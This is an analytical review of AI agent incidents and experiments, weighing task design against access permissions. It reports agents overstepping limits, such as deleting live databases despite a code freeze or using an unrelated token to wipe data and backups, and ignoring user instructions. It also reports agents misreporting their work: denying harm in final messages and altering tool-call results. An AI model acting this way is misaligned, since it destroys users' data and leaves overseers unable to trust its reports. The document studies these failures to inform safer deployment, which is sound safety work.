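The largest count comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public service in late 2025 and early 2026. It found that 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, and gives sending an email to a customer as an example.

Claude judged each call separately, using the instructions and conversation that came before it. Anthropic compared the results with internal data where it could, but for privacy reasons its staff couldn't read the customers' calls. Claude couldn't see much of the surrounding system. A call that deletes a table may look the same whether or not a backup exists, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 0.8%. Some of the calls were probably tests in which nothing real was at stake.

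The sample is also weighted toward reversible work. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. A coding agent may edit files hundreds of times in one job, while an agent that pays a bill might need only a few calls. The share of jobs that include an irreversible action could therefore be much larger than the share of calls that are irreversible. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job with 50 calls would have a 33% chance of including at least one. The real figure would be lower if irreversible calls cluster in certain jobs, as they probably do.

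The 0.8% measures how often agents take actions that would be hard to undo. These actions aren't necessarily mistakes, and most emails to customers, for example, are presumably fine.

Waghmare and Sufi's catalog of 536 agent tools gives a very different impression. It labels 115 of them, or 21%, irreversible. Among the 203 tools that change anything, the share is 57%. These labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, only about half of the ratings matched. Most of the others were higher. The catalog also rates each tool by the broadest effect it can have, while Anthropic counted what agents did, and agents spend much of their time reading and editing files. Many agents may therefore have access to irreversible tools that they seldom use.

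## What records of real incidents show

Six of the best-known public cases of agents misusing powerful tools happened between July 2025 and April 2026, and none involved an attacker. For each case, it helps to ask whether narrower access or a different task would have prevented the harm, and what the victims recovered.

### Access that the job didn't need

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database even though its user had declared a code freeze and told it many times to change nothing without permission. According to *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), the deletion was possible because the agent held credentials for the live database and its development work used the same database as the public site. A separate development database would have kept the live data out of reach, whatever the agent did. Changing the task is less promising,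 because the freeze was already an attempt to narrow it and, as only an instruction, couldn't block the deletion.

The user later reported that a rollback had restored the data, although the agent had told him this was impossible. Replit's chief executive promised him a refund, but Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that this depended on the executive's goodwill. They add that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions, which could be far less than a lost database is worth.

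In the 2026 OpenClaw case, an agent also failed to follow an instruction. OpenClaw is open-source software for running personal agents, and the user, an alignment director at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had told the agent only to suggest emails to delete. As the conversation grew, the agent compacted its context, replacing earlier text with a shorter version to save space. According to Wang and colleagues, the instruction disappeared in the process, and the agent then deleted more than 200 emails. IMDA warns about this weakness in limits that exist only in a prompt.

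Suggesting deletions requires only permission to read email. A read-only credential would have prevented the loss, since compacting the conversation doesn't change what a credential allows. Changing the task probably would not have helped, because the director had already chosen the safer version of the job, in which the agent proposes and a person acts. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Hua and colleagues report whether the director got the emails back.

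In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database. Jer Crane, the company's founder, reported that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the data and its backups in nine seconds. The agent was doing a routine job in a test system when a credential didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, looked for a token that would allow this, and found one in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete live data at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

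Explanations of this incident differ. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, attributes the data deletion to the agent's "autonomous decision". According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane put more weight on the systems around the agent. Railway accepted the deletion without asking for confirmation, its tokens had broad permissions, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data.

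Both explanations are right, since the data would have survived if either the agent or the token had been different. A token that worked only for domains would have prevented the deletion. A smaller task probably wouldn't have, because the job was already routine and confined to a test system. The agent's conduct connected the task to the live database, so this case fits the third view best. It also shows how easily a company can underestimate the largest possible loss. An accurate estimate would have required PocketOS to account for every token in every file the agent could read.

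When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote a "confession" listing the safety rules it had broken, but this is weak evidence about why it acted. Hua and colleagues consider an agent's own account insufficient to settle a claim. They cite a METR investigation of another incident, in which agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

Railway at first indicated that it couldn't recover the data, and PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway restored the data within days, apparently in full. The outage still lasted 30 hours. Railway then extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before a deletion becomes final, which makes the same mistake less damaging without changing any agent's task or permissions.

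### Two accounts of the Kiro outage

Amazon's cloud business suffered a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025, according to a Financial Times report that The Standard summarized. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers used. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual action. It said the interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

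The two accounts conflict less than Amazon's rebuttal suggests. Amazon explains why the agent could delete the environment, and the Financial Times explains why it tried to. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but it doesn't address the possibility that an engineer asked to make the same changes would never have considered doing so.

Each account also has a weakness. The Financial Times relied on unnamed employees, while Amazon sells Kiro and so has a reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't involve the product. Fortune (2026) describes a similar dispute about later outages at Amazon. Internal documents listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but somebody removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI and that AI wasn't the cause.

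If Amazon's account is correct, a narrower role would have prevented the December outage. Amazon has since required a second engineer to review access to live systems, which adds an approval gate. It's harder to judge whether a different task would have helped, because neither account describes what the engineers asked Kiro to do, but they could have asked it to propose the changes instead of making them. The service came back, and neither account mentions lost data.

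### Jobs that involve deleting or paying

In the remaining two cases, the agent needed a dangerous permission to do its job at all.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud in February 2026. He was also using Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and lists what it has built in a "state file". Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform started to build everything again. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete the duplicates.

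While the agent worked, Grigorev copied over an archive from the old computer, including a state file that listed the live infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses. The agent replaced the current state file with this one, then used Terraform to destroy everything it listed. This deleted the platform's automatic backups and its database, which held two and a half years of students' work.

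A separate cloud account for the new website would have put the course platform out of the agent's reach. Claude had advised Grigorev to keep the two projects apart, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Changing the task would also have protected the platform. The agent could have listed the duplicates for Grigorev to check and delete himself. He now does roughly this, reviewing every plan and running the commands himself.

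An approval gate might not have helped. The agent said it would use Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be cleaner, and Grigorev let it continue since the explanation sounded logical. He didn't know that the state file had changed. If the gate had shown only the command, he would probably have approved it. He would have been much more likely to refuse if the gate had listed the course database among the things to be deleted.

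Grigorev couldn't find any backup in his own account, so the deletion looked irreversible. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. To get a quick response, he needed a support plan that added about 10% to his cloud bill. He has since set up backups that Terraform doesn't control and a daily test that restores one of them.

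The other case, also from February 2026, involves Lobstar Wilde, an OpenAI employee's agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet. It was supposed to send 4 SOL, a modest sum in a widely traded cryptocurrency, to someone who had posted a sad story on X. Instead, it sent a huge holding of a memecoin. Wang and colleagues describe the mistake as a unit error and value the holding at $441,000, although one headline they cite gives $250,000.

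Recovering the money depended on the recipient's goodwill. A cap on each transfer would have prevented almost all of the loss. But an agent that gives money away has to be able to make payments, so it could still have sent a smaller gift to the wrong person. If the task had been to recommend gifts for the owner to send, the owner might have noticed the amount.

In all six cases, some change in access would have prevented or greatly reduced the harm. This supports the access view less than it seems to, because an agent can delete only what it can reach, so tighter permissions could have prevented any successful deletion. A list of successful deletions would therefore appear to support the access view even if access had little to do with which agents make mistakes.

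The incidents differ in whether the job required the kind of permission the agent used to do the damage. The Replit, OpenClaw and PocketOS agents had no need to delete anything from a live system or inbox, so a company could have removed that permission and lost nothing. To do their jobs, Grigorev's agent had to delete cloud infrastructure and Lobstar Wilde had to send money. Narrower access would have made their worst mistakes smaller, but wouldn't have ruled out mistakes of the same kind.

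Recovery depended heavily on the environment. Users regained their data or service in at least four of the six cases. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club did so only because their cloud providers could restore data that the customers had believed lost.

### Catalogs of incidents

Famous cases are unlikely to be typical, so researchers have also collected incidents in bulk. Wang and colleagues used AI agents to find 253 reported incidents and compare each with the most detailed source available, such as a company's own investigation. They confirmed 168 as recorded and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Seven remained unconfirmed.

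The other two reports conflicted with their sources. One, taken from a headline, was that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. If it was right, the case supports neither the task view nor the access view, because the agent didn't cause the deletion. But "human error" is ambiguous. Amazon blamed the Kiro outage on "user error", by which it meant that somebody had given the agent's user too much access.

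Wang and colleagues selected 199 verified reports in which an action the agent chose caused the harm and which they could study without training a model. Because every case involves such a choice, the catalog can't show how often agents' choices cause harm compared with, say, ordinary software faults. The researchers also rebuilt many of the cases as controlled experiments.

Only 72 of the 199 incidents did harm in the wild, meaning outside tests and demonstrations. Most of the others were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products. In 62 of the 72, there was no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases, followed by the disclosure of data and breaches of containment, with 10 each. Two AI models labeled each incident with one root cause, and a third model settled most disagreements:

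| Root cause | What the label means | Incidents out of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | The agent acted on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount | 23 |
| Unchecked authority | The agent took a serious step without the confirmation or limit that people would normally require | 21 |
| Goal overreach | The agent left its scope in order to reach its goal | 10 |
| Instruction disregard | The agent broke an explicit rule, such as a code freeze | 7 |
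| Anything else | Includes two cases of prompt injection | 11 |

The labels are only moderately reliable. When the third model labeled the 72 incidents again without seeing the first labels, it chose the same root cause for 55. The difference between 23 and 21 is therefore too small to show which cause is more common, though it is safe to say that both are common.

Prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated, but only two of the 72 real incidents. These counts raise doubts about the focus on attacks in rules such as Willison's lethal trifecta and Meta's Rule of Two. Prompt injection could still be a serious risk despite the low incident count. A company notices a missing database within minutes, but may never notice that an agent forwarded a private email. Defenses may also have stopped attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

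In Wang and colleagues' scheme, the label "unchecked authority" seems to support the access view, while "goal overreach" and "instruction disregard" seem to support the view that conduct matters. No label supports the task view, because the scheme has no category for tasks that are dangerous in themselves. If a company asked an agent to do something no agent should do, the incident would have to go under another label.

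*The Agent Incident Registry* is larger, with 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. Kumar and colleagues define its scope more broadly, including attacks on AI systems and cases in which a person acted on what an AI system had told them. In 184 records, somebody suffered an actual consequence. These include 87 of the registry's 92 "safety failures", events that happened without an attacker.

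These totals depend heavily on who publishes. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved actual harm. That share rises to 31% without the largest source, a website that publishes security research, and to 40% without the ten largest sources.

### Failures by type of coding task

The most detailed evidence about tasks comes from coding agents. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 problem reports that users of 13 AI coding systems had filed on GitHub. They used language models to narrow these to 789, then confirmed 547 safety failures by hand, all of which happened in ordinary use. In one, a developer asked an agent to set up cloud services for a small dataset, and the agent chose a database costing $375 a month. The developer noticed six months later, when the bill had reached $2,400 for something that should have cost about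 $30.

Two kinds of work, fixing bugs and setting up or configuring systems, accounted for over 65% of the failures. The table shows how far these differed from two quieter kinds of work:

| Type of task | What Al Hasan and Biswas found | Failures with high or critical severity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 125 cases of ignored instructions and 77 of destructive actions | 65% |
| Setup and configuration | 90 cases of ignored instructions and 65 of destructive actions | 68% |
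| Documentation | 46 failures of any kind | Less than half |
| Optimization | 18 failures of any kind | Less than half |

(One failure can include both an ignored instruction and a destructive action.)

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that failures increase with the amount of write access a task requires, and recommend stricter sandboxes for bug fixing and configuration than for work that mostly involves reading. This fits the minimum-access argument, since an agent has to change a system to configure it but can often write documentation without changing anything important.

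The figures don't show that bug fixing is riskier than other work, however, because nobody knows how many bug fixes went well. Suppose that bug fixing and setup caused exactly 65% of the failures. If they also made up 65% of the jobs that developers gave to agents, they failed as often as everything else. If they made up 40% of the jobs, they failed about 2.8 times as often, and if they made up 80%, less than half as often. All three shares are plausible, since fixing bugs is one of the main things people use coding agents for. Al Hasan and Biswas warn that their results show where reported failures are concentrated and aren't "comparative risk estimates".

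The severity figures are more useful because they compare failures with other failures, so they don't depend on how many jobs succeeded. Agent failures in configuration were more likely to cause serious damage than failures in documentation. In the earlier formula, this is evidence about the loss from a mistake, not the chance of making one. The figures still depend on what people report. A developer who loses a day's work to a bad bug fix will probably complain, but one who gets a slightly misleading comment may just correct it. The figure for optimization is also based on only 18 cases.

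Even a perfect count of incidents by task wouldn't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the access. Developers usually give an agent more access when they ask it to configure a server than when they ask it to write a manual. If configuration failures do more damage, that could be because the job requires dangerous permissions or because developers grant more permissions than it requires. To find out, researchers would need to compare the same task under different permissions. Al Hasan and Biswas looked for signs of write access in the reports, but didn't break down their results this way.

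The records also show failures in the agent's own conduct. The most common, in 221 of the 547 cases, was ignoring a user's instruction or constraint. In 100 cases, the agent got around an explicit access control or acted without required permission. In a sample of 15 failures, Al Hasan and Biswas traced nine to the model and six to the software around it. The sample is too small to generalize from, but it suggests that both matter.

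### What the records leave out

If a read-only credential stops an agent from deleting a customer table, the user usually sees an error message and carries on without reporting it. Kumar and colleagues note that people seldom report controls that work, and the sources for 390 of their 487 records don't establish whether a control worked or failed. Incident catalogs therefore contain many failures of access control and few successes, so they can't show how much harm good permissions prevent.

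The records also contain little information about what access the agent had. Kumar and colleagues planned to record each agent's tool access, but it is unknown in all 487 records. They did not analyze tool privilege because too few sources described it, and coverage of reversibility and the size of financial losses was also inadequate. Nobody can therefore use the registry to check whether agents with broad permissions cause more harm than agents with narrow ones, which is the most important comparison for the access view.

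The registry does record autonomy. Actual harm occurred in 8% of the records involving assistants, 8% of those involving agents that needed approval, 24% of those involving semi-autonomous agents and 54% of those involving fully autonomous ones. These differences might suggest that removing the approval gate makes an agent several times more dangerous.

The problem is how the cases became public. Some records describe real events, such as attacks in the wild and accidents, which people usually report because something has gone wrong. Others describe flaws that researchers found and demonstrated or reported to the company, nearly always before anyone was hurt. Combining the counts that Kumar and colleagues give for each group shows the effect:

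| Autonomy | All records with actual harm | Among real events | Among researchers' findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needs approval | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

At every level of autonomy, most real events involved harm and almost none of the researchers' findings did, with little visible difference between levels. The overall share involving harm rises from 8% to 54% because more than half of the records on fully autonomous agents describe real events, compared with 7 of 83 for assistants. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalog to give each level the same mix of disclosure routes, the shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%.

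This adjustment doesn't prove that autonomy is harmless. Only two of the real events involved agents that needed approval, so there is almost nothing to compare. Correcting for the disclosure route could also hide part of a true effect, because if autonomous agents do more harm, more of their cases will enter the registry as real events.

Labels can also leave out causes. When a report names several causes, Wang and colleagues choose the one closest to the agent's decision. They accurately label the DataTalks.Club deletion "wrong target", because the agent destroyed the live infrastructure instead of the duplicates. But the label doesn't show that Grigorev had combined two projects in one setup, or that the database had too little protection against deletion. The label can leave out a badly defined task too, because deleting the wrong database counts as "wrong target" even if the instructions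 were unclear.

The effect is strongest for the "unchecked authority" label, which Wang and colleagues use only when no other fits. Their count of 21 such incidents therefore probably understates how often a missing limit or confirmation contributed. In many of the 23 "wrong target" cases, the agent could make its mistake only because it had access to the wrong target. Wang and colleagues seem to agree, since they recommend least privilege to limit the damage from both kinds of incident. But one could equally argue that many cases of unchecked authority began with a task that needed a person's judgment.

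More reports of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Wang and colleagues found that reports seldom include the model's version, its instructions, the earlier conversation or the tool output that came just before the harmful action. A company that runs its own agents can log every run, including the safe ones, along with the task and the credentials the agent held. It could then calculate failure rates for each combination of task and permissions, although it would still have to vary the permissions deliberately to learn their effect.

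## What experiments show when access or task is changed

In an experiment, researchers can run the same job twice and change one thing, which they can't do with an incident record. They have removed the hazards behind real incidents, reworded tasks, added defenses and run the same model in different products.

### The Replit incident, rebuilt

Wang and colleagues treat an incident report as a claim that one feature of the environment, the hazard, made the harm more likely. To test the claim, they build two copies of the situation that differ only in the hazard. For a given model:

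Effect of the hazard = P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it)

The copy without the hazard is a matched control.

In the Replit rebuild, the agent works on a software project under a code freeze. A user reports that a demo application can no longer search for executives. An ordinary response is to fix the code and run the project's tests. In the incident version, the tests use the live database and begin by recreating its table of executives, which wipes 1,206 records. In the control, the tests create their tables in a temporary database, so running them does no damage.

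After each session, a program inspects the database to decide whether harm occurred. The agent's own account would be unreliable, since Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions across the replications.

The task is the same in both versions, but the agent's commands reach a different database in each, which is close to a difference in access settings. Across five current models, the agent wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. The rate varied widely between models. GPT-5.6-luna, for instance, kept the records in all 60 sessions of a repeat test.

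### What the harm rates measure

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran each of the five models three times on each version. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions and in at most 1% of control sessions.

The researchers designed the controls so that harm could not occur. They wrote a script that behaved recklessly, and a control passed only if this script did no damage. The low rate of harm in the controls therefore mostly confirms that the researchers built them properly, and is little evidence that removing the hazard cuts the risk to almost nothing.

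The 18% to 33% figure is the informative one because it measures how often agents fail to avoid a hazard they could have avoided. Attackers don't explain these failures, since the models also caused harm in 20% to 31% of incident sessions in the 48 replications without an attacker. Every model did worse in those replications than in the ones of prompt injection and similar attacks.

These are not accident rates for ordinary use, because each replication copies a situation that had already gone wrong once. The rates also varied enormously between replications. All five models caused harm in 18 of them, none did in 51, and the models split on the other 39. (The researchers' headline figure, that they reproduced 89% of the replications, includes 39 in which harm occurred only with older or weaker models or after changes to the test.)

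### Which hazards can permissions remove?

The replications cover very different hazards. The table sorts five of them by what narrower access could do.

| Hazard | Harm in incident sessions | Effect of narrower access |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that use the live database | About half, across five models | Separate credentials remove the hazard |
| A saved sign-in to a government health portal | 14 of 15, across five models | A browser without the sign-in removes it |
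| A cleanup script that reaches the user's home folder | 30 of 30 with GPT-5.6-luna | Confining the agent to the project folder removes it |
| Placeholder files that look like documents | 28 of 30 with GPT-5.6-luna | Little, because the job requires moving and deleting files |
| A payment amount in the wrong unit | 0 of 60 with GPT-5.6-luna | A cap limits the loss, but the agent must still be able to pay |

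The placeholder case comes from an incident with Cowork, an Anthropic agent. The user's documents were stored in Apple's iCloud, and the computer held only empty placeholders. While reorganizing the folder, the agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. A deployer could let the agent copy files but not delete them, though somebody else would then have to finish the reorganization. Soft deletion would help more, since it gives the user time to notice the loss before it becomes permanent.

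Wang and colleagues also tested two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, on ten destructive incidents. The file loss was the only incident the agents repeated, and both lost the files in all three attempts. In the Replit replication, both asked for permission because of the freeze.

The payment error depends much more on the model. Current models got the unit right, but Llama-3.1-8B, which is older and smaller, repeated the mistake. Replacing that model would have removed most of the danger without changing the task or the permissions.

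Wang and colleagues' results support the access view for shared credentials. But the researchers did not count how many of their hazards a permission change would remove, so the results can't show what share of accidents the access view covers.

### Does the environment matter more than the model?

Differences between replications explain 75% of the variance in harm rates, differences between root causes 18%, and differences between models only 2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that whether an incident repeats depends mostly on its environment and task.

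Each replication has its own task, tools, data and hazard. The Replit replication combines a bug fix with a shared database, while the wallet replication combines a payment with a confusing unit. If one produces more harm than the other, the difference could come from the task or the surroundings, so the 75% figure gives no reason to prefer the task view to the access view.

The 2% is also specific to the experiment. As Lewontin pointed out, a factor that varies little in a sample explains little of the variation, and the five models are all recent and from leading companies. When Wang and colleagues tested a sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 of the replications, it caused harm in 12% of incident sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the original five.

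### Changing the task

The best evidence about tasks comes from 208 sessions in which an agent did harm. Wang and colleagues restarted each session just before the first harmful step and had the same model choose again five times. They then changed one thing in the text the model had read and repeated the five trials.

In 63 of the 208 sessions (30%), harm fell by at least half when the researchers removed the task's request for the harmful step or the pressure to finish. The test required the 95% confidence intervals for the two harm rates not to overlap. With five choices on each side, that happens only if harm drops from five out of five to zero, so the true share of sessions in which the task's wording mattered is probably higher.

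This supports the task view, but not only that view. In 53 sessions, a warning about the hazard also halved harm wherever the researchers placed it, which suggests that the agent had not recognized the danger. In 62 sessions, more than one change reduced harm, so the harm had more than one cause.

In another 42 sessions, the model took the harmful step at least four times out of five, and no single change halved the harm, not even a warning immediately before the step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Gemini 3.5 Flash was the model in 37 of these sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna was in none. The models had the same tasks and the same access, so the difference seems to come from how they behave.

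Wang and colleagues also reran whole sessions on the replications where each model had done worst. Some of these contained a safe way to finish the job, such as a command that ran the tests on a temporary database. When the safe way was available but the task didn't mention it, the harm rate remained at 67% to 100%. When the task mentioned it by name, the rate fell to between 17% and 60%. The agent's permissions were the same in both cases, so a deployer can sometimes reduce harm a lot by adding one sentence to the request.

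A larger replication tested what agents do when they can't do their task honestly. It copied the start of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, working in separate sandboxes, began to coordinate on a message board. Some of those agents later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replication, 70 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 each had to decrypt something, but half lacked the key, which had supposedly gone to another agent. A configuration file listed a message board, and nothing forbade using it.

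All 35 agents without a key read the board, and 11 of them posted requests for help. Across all the runs, none of the 233 agents with a key opened the board. Every agent could reach it, so the difference is explained by whether the agent could finish its task, not by access. In the control, the board was still running but the file listed a read-only copy instead, and none of the 70 agents posted. Information about access changed the agents' behavior even though their actual access stayed the same.

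### Warnings and other defenses

The tests on the worst replications included several kinds of warning. Without one, the five models caused harm in 85% to 98% of sessions.

| Text added to the session | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| A neutral note of the same length | 83% to 98% |
| The user's rule, repeated in the request | 67% to 80% |
| The hazard alone | 58% to 82% |
| The hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |

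For Replit, the most effective note warned that the tests would drop the live database. A rule against making changes probably helps less because an agent that doesn't know what the tests do has no reason to think that running them breaks the rule.

Such warnings require somebody to know about the hazard in advance. A company that had noticed its tests used the live database would do better to separate the tests from the database. Warnings are more useful for hazards that permissions can't remove, such as the placeholder files. A program could detect an empty file and attach a note automatically.

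About half of the replications also ran with defenses taken from the incident reports or the companies' own fixes. For some, Wang and colleagues adapted the test so that the same harm takes a form the defense may not recognize. The table adds up the results for all five models.

| Defense | Sessions with harm | With the adapted version |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
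| Checks on tool calls, such as allowlists, narrow credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

The rows cover different replications, so small differences between them mean little. Still, the results are fairly good evidence that controls outside the model work better than instructions, as the access view predicts.

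The adapted versions show how much depends on the details of a control. In one replication, a check blocked web addresses that the site had marked as off limits to automated visitors. The researchers moved the same data to an address the site had not marked, and GPT-5.6-luna fetched it every time. In another, an agent used a tool whose description had changed after the user approved the tool. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval applied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it applied to a digital fingerprint of the description. Both count as approval controls, so a report that "the agent had tool approval" reveals little about how safe the agent was.

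Confirmation prevented all harm, but the simulated user was more reliable than most real users. It approved only actions requested in the task and never got tired or distracted.

Confirmation can also stop useful work. GPT-5.6-luna completed 94 of 234 tasks (40%) without a defense but only 7 of 27 (26%) with confirmation, perhaps because it stopped and waited or because the simulated user refused a step the task needed. The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash rising from 57% to 81%. Asking for consent probably didn't make the models more capable. The sessions with confirmation came from a smaller set of replications, which may have been easier, so it is unclear how much useful work confirmation prevents.

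### One model in four products

The replications vary the hazard and the wording but mostly keep the software around the model the same. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mainly varied the software instead. They gave four coding products 500 ordinary requests, with about 7,500 runs in total, and recorded how often the agent took an out-of-scope action.

In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are obviously rubbish, but a third, an old settings file, contains the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. The experiment used fixed rules, rather than a language model, to judge whether each run had gone out of scope.

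The table shows how often three models went out of scope in each product. The last column is an average for the product.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

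Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, an open-source product. It completed slightly more tasks in OpenHands, so the lower rate there wasn't due to doing less work.

Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to permissions, describing OpenHands as a product that asks before continuing and the other three as permissive. But an approval gate can't explain the gap, because the settings they list show that they had switched off interactive confirmation in both OpenHands and Claude Code. Both products also ran in containers where they could execute commands and change files.

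Many other differences between the products could explain the result. Each product has its own built-in instructions, tools and rules for when to stop. Qu and colleagues also gave OpenHands ten minutes per run instead of five and left out its runs that timed out. Because all of these differ at once, the comparison can't show which one matters. It is safest to read the study as a comparison of different agents with similar access, which supports the view that conduct matters.

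The 27.7% figure may also rest on fewer runs than it appears to. In the published results, 8.8% of Sonnet 4.6's runs in Claude Code included a critical out-of-scope action. That would be 44 of 500 runs, but the researchers counted only 14 such actions. Both percentages fit a sample of 159 runs exactly. The 95% confidence interval for the 27.7% figure would then be about 21% to 35%, still far above the rate for OpenHands.

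No product was safest for every kind of request, as the third view predicts. With GLM-4.6, OpenHands went out of scope in about 40% of the cleanup scenarios and Claude Code in 8%. In scenarios that tempted the agent to change settings it should have left alone, Claude Code did so in 45% and OpenHands in none. These rates come from only 20 to 25 scenarios each, but the differences are large.

### A second benchmark reverses the ranking

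Some of the same researchers later built a benchmark to provoke this behavior. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four products with five models each in 10,000 runs and flagged 19.51% of them. The rates ranged from 4.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex in Gemini CLI to 57.2% for GLM-5 in OpenHands.

SNARE steers its runs towards the types of scenario that have already caused trouble, and it adds pressure, such as a claim that a demonstration starts in five minutes, an invitation to clean up anything else, or a tempting file of passwords. The 19.51% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents overstep in normal work.

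OpenHands, the safest product in the earlier study, was the worst in this one. With Sonnet 4.6, SNARE flagged 42.8% of its runs, compared with 19.6% for Claude Code. The most likely reason is that the definition changed. SNARE flags a run if the agent triggers one of the scenario's traps, or if it leaves behind or removes any file without being asked to. Counting only the traps, the average rate stayed between 1.6% and 6.5% over the course of the runs, so most of the flagged runs must have been flagged only for a file. A product that leaves a harmless temporary file after every job would be flagged every time.

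Results from other studies differ on how much the product, meaning the software around the model, matters. In SNARE, the product explained 56% of the variation in rates, the model 21% and the pairing of the two 23%. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in five products on 100 everyday tasks, for a total of 53,100 runs. There, the model explained 75.5% of the variation in safety failures and the product only 4.7%.

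Part of the explanation is that ShellBench includes both small models and the most capable ones available in late 2026, so differences between models can explain more of the variation in results. Its safety failures are also partly failures to finish the work. In the tasks chosen for public release, the most common one was a plan that left nobody to pick up a child from school, and an answer that didn't mention the pickup also counted as a failure.

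Two smaller comparisons suggest that an average can hide large effects. *HarnessRisk* (2026) found that the same model could be more than four times less safe in one product than in another. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) found that the choice of product affected safety more for strong models than for weak ones. Both results are consistent with ShellBench, because a product could make some models safer and others more dangerous, with little effect on average. A company should therefore test the exact pairing of model and product it plans to use.

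### Does it help to state the scope?

Defenders of the task view recommend describing tasks precisely. Qu and colleagues tested a version of this advice in Claude Code with 76 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair were identical, except that one included a statement of what the agent was allowed to do.

Three models went out of scope in 0% to 3.9% of runs with the statement and 15.8% to 21.1% without it, an increase of 12 to 17 percentage points. The files and the agent's permissions were the same, so the wording caused the difference.

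The effect was much smaller in the full benchmark, where the 500 scenarios differ in several ways at once. The most explicit statements of scope lowered the rate there by only about 3 points for the two models that the researchers analyzed, which could be chance. The researchers had picked the 76 pairs by hand and consider the larger figure an upper bound. Results for those pairs were also unstable, since one model's rate without the statement was 21.1% in one run and 6.6% in another.

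Stating the scope takes little effort and seems to help at least sometimes, but it works only if the agent can tell that an action falls outside the scope. This may be why repeating a rule had so little effect in Wang and colleagues' tests.

### The experiment that is still missing

None of these experiments settles whether risk comes mainly from the task or from access, because none varies both independently. An experiment could settle this by taking many tasks and many access settings and testing agents on every combination.

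Suppose researchers build one company's customer database, with the same backups and the same ordinary hazards throughout, such as two customers with similar names. They write 20 tasks, from counting customers to deleting dormant ones. Each task runs under four access settings:

- the minimum access for the task
- the minimum plus write access that the task doesn't need
- an administrator's account
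- an administrator's account with an approval gate

With 100 runs per combination, that makes 8,000 runs for each model.

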